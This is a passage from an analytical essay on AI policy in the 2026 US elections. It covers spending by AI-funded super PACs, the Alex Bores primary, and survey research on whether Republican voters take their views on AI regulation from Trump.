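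A poll about campaign money has the same weakness. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs with AI money. One of the poll's two sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for AI regulation. If even a third of those voters had acted on their answer, such a candidate would have lost about a quarter of the electorate, which hardly any candidate could overcome. Yet most candidates with this kind of backing won in November. Voters may not have known who paid for the advertisements, because the super PACs have names like Think Big, American Mission, and Jobs and Democracy PAC.

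A better survey would apply Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint method to hypothetical candidates who differ in features such as party and positions on several issues, including AI, so that respondents would not have to choose on AI policy alone. It would still leave out advertising and the effort of finding out where candidates stand.

### Two groups with AI money

Most of the advertising about AI policy in 2026 came from two networks of super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with a plan borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 that industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes this as making an example of him to deter other politicians from crossing the industry.

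Leading the Future wants a single national framework with light rules instead of separate state laws. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025 (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Its rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation and had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from the AI developer Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). Both networks therefore depend on people who make their money from AI. NDTV Profit gives these totals for the whole campaign.

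| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, elected | 41 | 10 |

On these figures the industry's candidates won 85% of the time, compared with 59%. But Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 37.5% chance would expect 41 winners even if its money had no effect. Leading the Future's early choices fit this pattern. In May it was supporting Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners with Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

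Most of the riskier candidates it backed lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, lists Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina and the House candidates Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint among the losers. Estimates of what super PACs close to the industry spent on Graham range from $4 million to $5 million.

Neither network did much in the general election. The Intercept's analysis of official records, summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in November. The Intercept's reporter thought they had retreated once they saw how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said primaries were a better use of money because advertising can make a little-known candidate familiar and shape her approach to AI, according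 to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both explanations could be true. Either way, voters in most of the close races that decided control of Congress heard little from the two groups that cared most about AI policy.

The sharpest disagreement between them was over whether federal law should replace the states' rules, and the contest was not simply for or against safety rules. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte in his California primary, and a month later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. A voter could see hundreds of advertisements from the competing groups without learning that they disagreed most about federal and state law.

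### Alex Bores in New York

Bores came closest to testing whether frontier safety rules win votes. He was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He campaigned on mandatory reporting, independent safety testing of frontier models and plans for a possible kill switch. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

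Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, most of it from the Public First network. Bores lost even though his side had more than twice as much AI money as his opponents. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to support Lasher. Including that money, the two sides were about equal.

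The primary did not offer a clear choice between supporting and opposing AI rules, because a voter who wanted AI regulated could also reasonably choose Lasher. He promised to back a national moratorium on data center construction and limits on the government's use of AI for surveillance. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that had taken an interest in the race that he would not take his cues from them. He also had the endorsements of Governor Kathy Hochul and of his mentor, Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat.

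Leading the Future did not campaign on AI either. Its advertisements attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a data company that many Democrats dislike, and for taking donations from Palantir employees. Presumably the group concluded that Manhattan Democrats would not vote against him for regulating AI. Its choice of attack may be better evidence about public opinion than the election result.

Some people think the attacks helped Bores. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), the analyst Noah Daponte-Smith pointed out months before the vote that Bores could present himself as a victim of AI oligarchs. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April and within four points in the polls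 from May, some of which had him ahead. But Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, as weaker candidates faded. And most of the money for Bores arrived late, so any gain in the polls could have come from the national attention, the advertising or his own campaign.

Transformer concludes that AI was not yet a winning issue, but that opposing the industry need not be catastrophic. The second conclusion seems safer than the first. About a quarter of the votes went to other candidates, including a grandson of President Kennedy who won 10.8%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. The result would look the same whether Bores gained five points from his position on AI and lost nine from Lasher's endorsements, or gained nothing from AI and lost four.

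The effect of his defeat on the AI industry's political donations is easier to trace. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's role that he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. The employees who objected, a few hundred people (the exact number is unclear), may have affected the industry's political spending more than Manhattan's voters did.

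### Races in November

Other candidates with a record on AI did better, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California. Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener. Both had other issues to run on, and an opponent of regulation was never likely to win Wiener's Bay Area seat.

Democrats also won by attacking data centers and technology billionaires, which Miller and colleagues call the playbook of the election. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa was elected governor and Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races, although Elon Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting them there. Sherrod Brown won in Ohio, two years after the crypto industry helped remove him from the Senate.

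These results are hard to read as a verdict on AI, though some politicians read them that way. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called them the "early tremor" of a bigger earthquake. But Democrats won almost everywhere. Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. A swing of that size must have had causes much larger than AI, and Democrats who never mentioned a data center also gained from it. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had turned against rural data centers before the election, so voters who disliked them did not need to choose Hinojosa.

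Contests between members of the same party avoid this problem, because a national swing to the Democrats can't explain their results. In California, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, after Guardrails Alliance, a group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, campaigned against him. In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who helps lead House Democrats' work on AI, and she narrowly beat a more left-wing challenger in the March primary. Both results pleased supporters of regulation, but incumbents win and lose primaries for many reasons, and two or three races are far too few to average those reasons out.

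### Why the results cannot isolate AI

Without a suitable comparison, even a hundred races would not show whether campaigning on AI wins votes, because a count of winners does not separate the effect of the message from the reasons for sending it. Candidates chose whether to talk about AI, and the ones who did probably had voters who already cared about it. The super PACs chose whom to support, often because they expected that person to win.

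A better analysis would compare each candidate's result with her party's normal result. Suppose Democrats who campaigned on data centers gained 11 points on the previous election, while Democrats in otherwise similar districts gained 10. The message might then be worth one point, which could decide a close race but wouldn't be visible in a list of winners. Researchers would still need to rule out other explanations, such as better candidates or angrier voters who live near a data center. None of the analyses published in the weeks after 3 November makes this comparison. They are mostly lists of who spent what and who won.

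Campaigns could learn more about which messages win votes by randomising them. A candidate who supports testing of frontier models could send letters about it to a random half of the precincts in her district and letters about prices to the other half. Precinct results would show which letter won more votes. Campaigns run such tests but rarely publish them. The same design could compare frontier safety with data centers, but nobody made that comparison in 2026. Hinojosa and Brown talked mainly about data centers, Rutinel about state laws that cover many uses of AI, and only Bores made frontier models central to a well-funded race.

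### What politicians took from it

Politicians draw lessons from an election before anyone has studied it carefully. If a legislator believes that her colleague lost because he took the AI industry's money, she will be careful about taking it herself, even if he really lost because of inflation. Public demand for regulation can therefore influence politicians before anyone has shown that it changes votes. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending, though he has an interest in their believing this.

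There is some sign of it among the people Leading the Future helped to elect. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won. Byron Donalds had already endorsed state AI rules in Florida, after the group spent more than $2 million on advertising for him. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom the group supported with nearly $600,000, stayed closer to its position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

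The industry may not need many loyal allies, though. The group's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators can block frontier safety rules. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

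## Do voters take their views on AI from their party?

A frontier safety law would need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Republican senators will find it easier to support one if their voters want it. Most Republican voters tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, even though Trump has mostly opposed it. But people often adopt the positions of politicians they already like. If Republican voters do this on AI, their support for new rules could fall once Trump campaigns against a specific bill.

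### How leaders shape opinion

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the standard account of how this happens. In his model, people *receive* a political message only if they pay enough attention. They *accept* it unless they notice that it conflicts with their loyalties or values, which attentive people are better at noticing. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they *sample* from the messages they have accepted and answer with whatever comes to mind.

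When leaders of both parties send the same message, attentive people in both parties move toward it. When leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart because each group accepts its own side's message, while inattentive people hardly change because they have heard little from either side. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders backed the war, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives both supported it more than inattentive people did. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war.

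Suppose that 80% of attentive Republicans and 20% of inattentive ones hear that Trump opposes an AI bill, and that a quarter of those who hear it switch from support to opposition. Support would fall by 20 points among attentive Republicans and 5 points among inattentive ones.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz tested whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. A single poll can't answer this because it shows only that votes and policy views go together, so Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, from periods when an issue suddenly became prominent. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore attacked the idea. As the campaign went on, people's views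 of the proposal matched their choice of candidate more closely, mostly because they learned where the candidates stood and changed their view to match their candidate's, rather than switching candidates.

Lenz reached a similar conclusion about the Dutch election of May 1986, held less than a month after the Chernobyl accident. Few Dutch voters seem to have switched to a party that shared their view of nuclear power. He did find that voters judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy. An AI disaster might therefore turn voters against a government without leading them to choose candidates for their positions on AI testing.

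### Trump's contradictory statements

A Republican who agrees with a Republican leader may be loyal to him or may simply share his ideology. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope separated these explanations by using real statements from Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same policies. They told some respondents that he supported the liberal position, told others that he supported the conservative one, and told a control group nothing about his views. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans were among the most likely to follow him, as were self-described conservatives, even when his position was liberal.

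Respondents who knew little about politics also followed him more than others did. This is compatible with Zaller's model, because the experiment gave everyone the cue. Outside a survey, people who know little about politics often never hear what a leader thinks.

Barber and Pope repeated the experiment in 2018 with 978 people and 20 issues (*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, 2023). They first asked how much each person cared about each issue. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table shows how far Trump's stated position moved Republicans on this scale.

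| Position attributed to Trump | Republicans who did not care about the issue at all | Republicans who cared very much |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| Conservative | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.18 |

A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it, which is a large effect for one sentence in a survey. Republicans who cared about an issue seem to have resisted Trump somewhat when he took a liberal position and followed him more readily when he took a conservative one. But the confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the effect of caring about an issue is much less certain than Trump's influence.

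If the pattern holds for AI, making Republicans care more about it would not protect their support for rules, because people expect a Republican leader to oppose regulation. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played people speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Trump, and compared the effects with an actor's reading of the same words. The leaders influenced beliefs beyond the content of the speech only when they said something unexpected to members of their own party. Trump might therefore change more Republican minds by endorsing binding frontier safety rules, which would be unexpected, than by opposing them.

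### Whether arguments still work

A strong party cue would be a serious problem for safety campaigners if it also stopped people from listening to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether it does, using 24 policy issues and 48 messages. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for their own party's candidate in 2020. On each of five issues, a respondent saw their party leader's position (Trump's or Biden's), a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. Some Republicans, for example, learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding terrorism suspects and then immediately read a message arguing that it produces mostly useless information (quoted in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*).

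In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), the party leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed with it. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, checked the analysis in several ways and got the same result. Suppose that 60% of Republicans support a testing requirement, that Trump's opposition lowers this by 8 points, and that a good argument raises it by 5. If the two effects add up, support is 57% among Republicans who hear both and 52% among those who hear only Trump's position, so the argument is still worth making.

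In the experiment, Trump and Biden gave no reasons for their positions. In a real dispute over an AI bill, Trump would say that the bill helps China, friendly commentators would repeat this for weeks, and many Republicans would never hear the other side. The experiment shows that people loyal to a party still respond to arguments, but campaigners have to get those arguments to them.

Facts may also weaken the influence of a party cue. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes an experiment in which information about a policy reduced the effect of party guidance, whereas getting people to think harder made no significant difference. Suspicion about motives can also reduce it. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found in three survey experiments that people followed their party much less after reading that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind its position. Critics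 of Trump's AI policy can easily make this charge, since the AI industry has spent heavily on its allies' campaigns.

Unlike arguments, endorsements can also put people off. *Endorsements vs. information*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, found that an endorsement from Trump in October 2020 made his supporters keener to get vaccinated and his opponents less keen, while information about the vaccine's effectiveness moved both sides in the same direction by similar amounts. By April 2021, endorsements from Obama and Biden had put off unvaccinated people in both parties. An AI safety campaign that recruits a famous Democrat may therefore lose Republicans, and might do better to explain what the rules would do.

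The effects can be smaller for an unfamiliar technology. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When the messenger was from the respondent's own party rather than the other one, trust in the messenger rose by more than a point on a scale from 0 to 10, but support for the technology rose by only about 0.4. Respondents apparently still formed most of their opinion of the technology on their own.

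### How climate change became partisan

Republican and Democratic voters once largely agreed about climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect in his 1988 presidential campaign. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about four in ten Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought so. Republicans had become only a little more sceptical, so most of the gap opened because more Democrats became convinced.

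The partisan split among voters on climate change followed a split among party leaders. In late 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and many Republicans attacked it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate. Average opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Later, Republican graduates became less likely than other Republicans to blame humans for warming, while Democratic graduates became more likely than other Democrats to do so. Zaller's model predicts this pattern, since graduates tend to follow politics more closely. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes it as a general tendency on issues where party leaders actively disagree.

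Republican voters' doubts about climate change may have been more a reaction against Democrats than a result of following their own leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it more often than Republican sceptics, and that Republican doubts grew after Democratic messages. If AI follows the same pattern, Democratic promises of strict AI laws could make Republican voters less supportive of such laws even if Trump said nothing.

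AI differs from climate change in ways that might slow the partisan split. Oil and coal companies employed many people in Republican states, whereas most leading AI developers are in California. Several prominent Republicans, including Josh Hawley, have also attacked the AI industry from the right, so a Republican voter who wants AI regulated can find a party leader who agrees.

### What following would look like on AI

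If voters take their views on AI from their parties, the partisan gap should open after party leaders disagree and widen mainly among people who follow politics. Each party's voters should also move toward their leaders' position, with Republicans becoming more relaxed about AI and Democrats more worried.

The disagreement between party leaders can only be dated approximately, because Trump chose a hands-off approach at the start of 2025 but Democratic leaders took no clear opposing position for more than a year. Voters' views that already differed in 2022 can't be a response to either side's position.

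Only questions that pollsters have repeated in the same words can show when a gap between the parties opened. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares several years of answers about whether AI's growing use makes people more concerned than excited. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compares confidence in the government and in companies in 2024 and February 2026. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. In the table, a positive gap means the figure was higher among Democrats.

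| Answer | Period | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 to 2025 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% | −13 to +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 to 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% | −16 to +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% | −1 to +12 |
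| AI should be regulated (local officials) | 2022 to 2023 | 43% to 68% | 75% to 84% | +32 to +16 |

Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats until 2025, so the parties' equal concern that year may have come from Democratic concern rising while Republican concern fell. Democratic concern had already risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, before the parties' leaders disagreed, so the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a likelier reason for most of the rise than cues from party leaders. The nine-point fall among Republicans is more consistent with such cues, given Trump's enthusiasm for AI, though some of it may have come before he returned to office.

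The large reversal in confidence in the government probably has little to do with AI. "The US government" meant Biden's administration in 2024 and Trump's in 2026, and people trust a government more when their own party runs it. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the United States. These Democrats still had faith in regulation but doubted that Trump would regulate.

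The question about companies is more revealing because the companies did not change hands in 2025. Republican and Democratic voters gave almost identical answers in 2024, then moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, as one would expect if they were responding to Trump's alliance with the heads of AI companies. Democrats could have reacted to seeing executives side with a president they dislike, without any Democratic leader telling them what to think, but their view of the industry would still depend partly on party loyalty.

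Among local officials, the gap between the parties over AI regulation halved in a year. These officials are politicians themselves, and they were surveyed while national leaders still mostly agreed on the issue. The gap was already large before Trump and the Democrats disagreed about regulation, and its narrowing shows that events can bring the parties closer as well as drive them apart. In both years, officials from the two parties held similar views about most of AI's risks and benefits, and differed much more over policy.

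### Gaps over policy and importance in 2026

In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 24-point gap is not small, but Annenberg emphasised how little polarization it found, based partly on a question about whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, and this 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight issues in the survey. However, a question that names the two candidates mostly measures which of them people prefer.

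Other polls found different gaps. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted "significant regulation" in April, an 11-point gap. In October, a poll of likely voters in Georgia for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found a 21-point gap. That month, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans nationwide thought AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked different people different questions, so these figures can't show whether the gap changed over time.

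Much of the policy gap probably comes from older disagreements about government. Verasight also asked about other industries, and pharmaceuticals was the only one besides AI for which a majority of Republicans wanted significant regulation. Republicans were therefore less keen than Democrats to regulate AI, but keener to regulate it than most other industries. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, the parties hardly differed. Companies were the most common answer in both, chosen by 41% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans.

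Views of business may have a similar effect. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, who sorted people into four groups by what they believed AI would do to the economy. People who expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses. Optimists preferred policies that would help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs lined up with people's existing political preferences, which the researchers think would make AI easy for politicians to exploit. As Lenz's work shows, however, researchers can't tell from a survey taken at one moment whether people got their beliefs about AI from their party or chose their party because of how they see companies and workers.

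The parties' voters also differ over how much AI matters. In a Pew Research Center survey of registered voters in autumn 2026, 54% of those supporting a Democrat for Congress called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those supporting a Republican. The gap was more than twice as wide on environment and climate policy, at 66% and 15%.

Even that comparison makes AI look more partisan than it is. Democrats' supporters rated 12 of Pew's 16 issues as more important than Republicans' supporters did, perhaps because voters whose party is out of power feel more urgency about everything. Averaged over all 16, they were 13 points more likely to call an issue very important, so only about seven points of the 20-point gap on AI are specific to it. AI ranked ninth among Democrats' supporters and twelfth among Republicans'. Whatever the reason for the gap, a Republican politician still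 risks less by ignoring AI than a Democrat does.

### Whether Republicans have followed Trump

Republicans have moved toward Trump's attitude to AI, becoming less worried about it and less distrustful of AI companies, but most have not followed him on policy. In the Georgia poll, 61% of Republicans wanted the US government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The pollsters called them between 7 and 15 October, about two weeks after Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and praised it as a way for them to "self-police".

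Many Republicans also disagree with Trump on data centers. He has said that he would want one in his town, but 44% of Republican supporters told Pew that they dislike political leaders who support building data centers nearby. Another 42% said they neither like nor dislike such leaders, and only 14% said they like them, so few had adopted his enthusiasm.

Trump may still have influenced Republicans' views, because nobody knows what they would think without him. Perhaps 65% of them, instead of 53%, would have told the Annenberg survey that there was too little regulation. Answers to the same policy questions since 2024, broken down by party, would help show whether their views changed. Annenberg repeated its question in the summer of 2026 and found no significant change in overall demand for regulation, but the two surveys were only a few months apart.

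Many Republicans may also not know what Trump thinks about AI regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 22% of them said that Harris would have handled it about the same as Trump, while only 6% said so about immigration. In Zaller's terms, a cue can't persuade people who haven't received it. If Republicans still favour regulation because they don't know Trump's position, their support is fragile, since he could make his position known in a week of speeches.

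Verasight's data suggest firmer support for regulation. Of the people who had voted in a 2024 primary, 71% wanted significant regulation, more than in any other group in the survey. If Republicans who follow politics were taking their view from Trump, Republican primary voters should be less supportive than Republicans overall, 54% of whom wanted significant regulation. But if primary voters were split evenly between the two parties, more than 88% of the Democrats among them would then have to want significant regulation for the total to reach 71%. This is possible but seems unlikely. A direct comparison of attentive and inattentive Republicans would settle the question.

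### Messages without names and candidates with labels

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking state AI laws. They showed respondents five quotations from leaders without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley that AI is working against ordinary people. A smaller share, 35%, agreed with a statement by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, in favour of cutting red tape to help American companies win, and 21% disagreed.

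The low score for Sacks suggests that Trump's position has limited appeal on its own. But the statements differ in more than their attitude to regulation, and hardly anyone would object to moral discernment. The test also left out the names, so it measured the messages without the cues. If half of the respondents had seen the names, comparing the two halves would have shown how much more Republicans favor Sacks's statement when they know it is his.

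A separate experiment by Toscano and Stone came closer to testing party labels. They randomly told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in the district held a particular position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates of both parties did better when they supported making AI companies liable for harming children. Republican candidates who supported limiting state AI laws did worse in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, including among Republican-leaning voters. In states that lean Democratic, Republican-leaning voters preferred Republican candidates who wanted such limits.

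These voters seem to have judged federal power by which party's laws it would override. A Republican in California may want Congress to cancel state laws written by Democrats, but in Utah Congress would be cancelling laws written by Republicans. However, the experiment gave party labels to candidates rather than policies, so it doesn't show whether people would change their minds about liability after hearing that Trump opposed it.

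Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a survey experiment that randomly varies what a media message says and who delivers it, to separate the effects of the two. The messages cover racial bias in automated decisions, job losses and the social effects of language models, but not frontier safety. The abstract does not report the results.

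The same approach would work for a bill such as the FRONTIER Act. Researchers could describe the bill to everyone in the same words, then randomly add that Trump supports it, that Trump opposes it, that Democratic leaders support it, or nothing. They would need about 1,500 Republicans for each version to detect a five-point effect reliably. They would also need to ask separately about trust in AI companies, how important the issue is, and support for specific policies, because a cue could make Republicans trust AI companies more without changing their support for testing.

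### How AI bills become partisan

Voters can follow their parties only after politicians have taken sides, and politicians have not always done so on AI bills. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines four early state laws on AI and reports a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. It identifies four things that can set off a partisan fight over a new issue: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into.

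Idaho's law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial shows how much the definition of the problem matters. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a real problem, so supporters dropped the requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the revised bill unanimously.

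In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after industry groups testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and several Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for it.

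Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", where a bill's supporters try to place it in the policy area where it will cause the least conflict. Frontier safety rules seem well suited to this strategy because loss of control over AI is a new problem that is not associated with either party and has no obvious connection with race, abortion or taxes. But four laws are a small sample. It includes no failed bills, and all four laws passed before ChatGPT's release, when AI companies had less money to spend on lobbying.

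The survey of legislators suggests that the parties would divide first over government's role in regulating AI. Requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products had the support of 45% of legislators, with no significant difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more expertise and capacity in AI, and only 38% of them preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 67% of Democrats. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, the survey could easily have missed a 15-point gap over risk assessments, but the disagreement over government's role is too large to dismiss. A bill that requires developers to test their own models may therefore keep Republican votes that it would lose if it also funded government experts to check the results.
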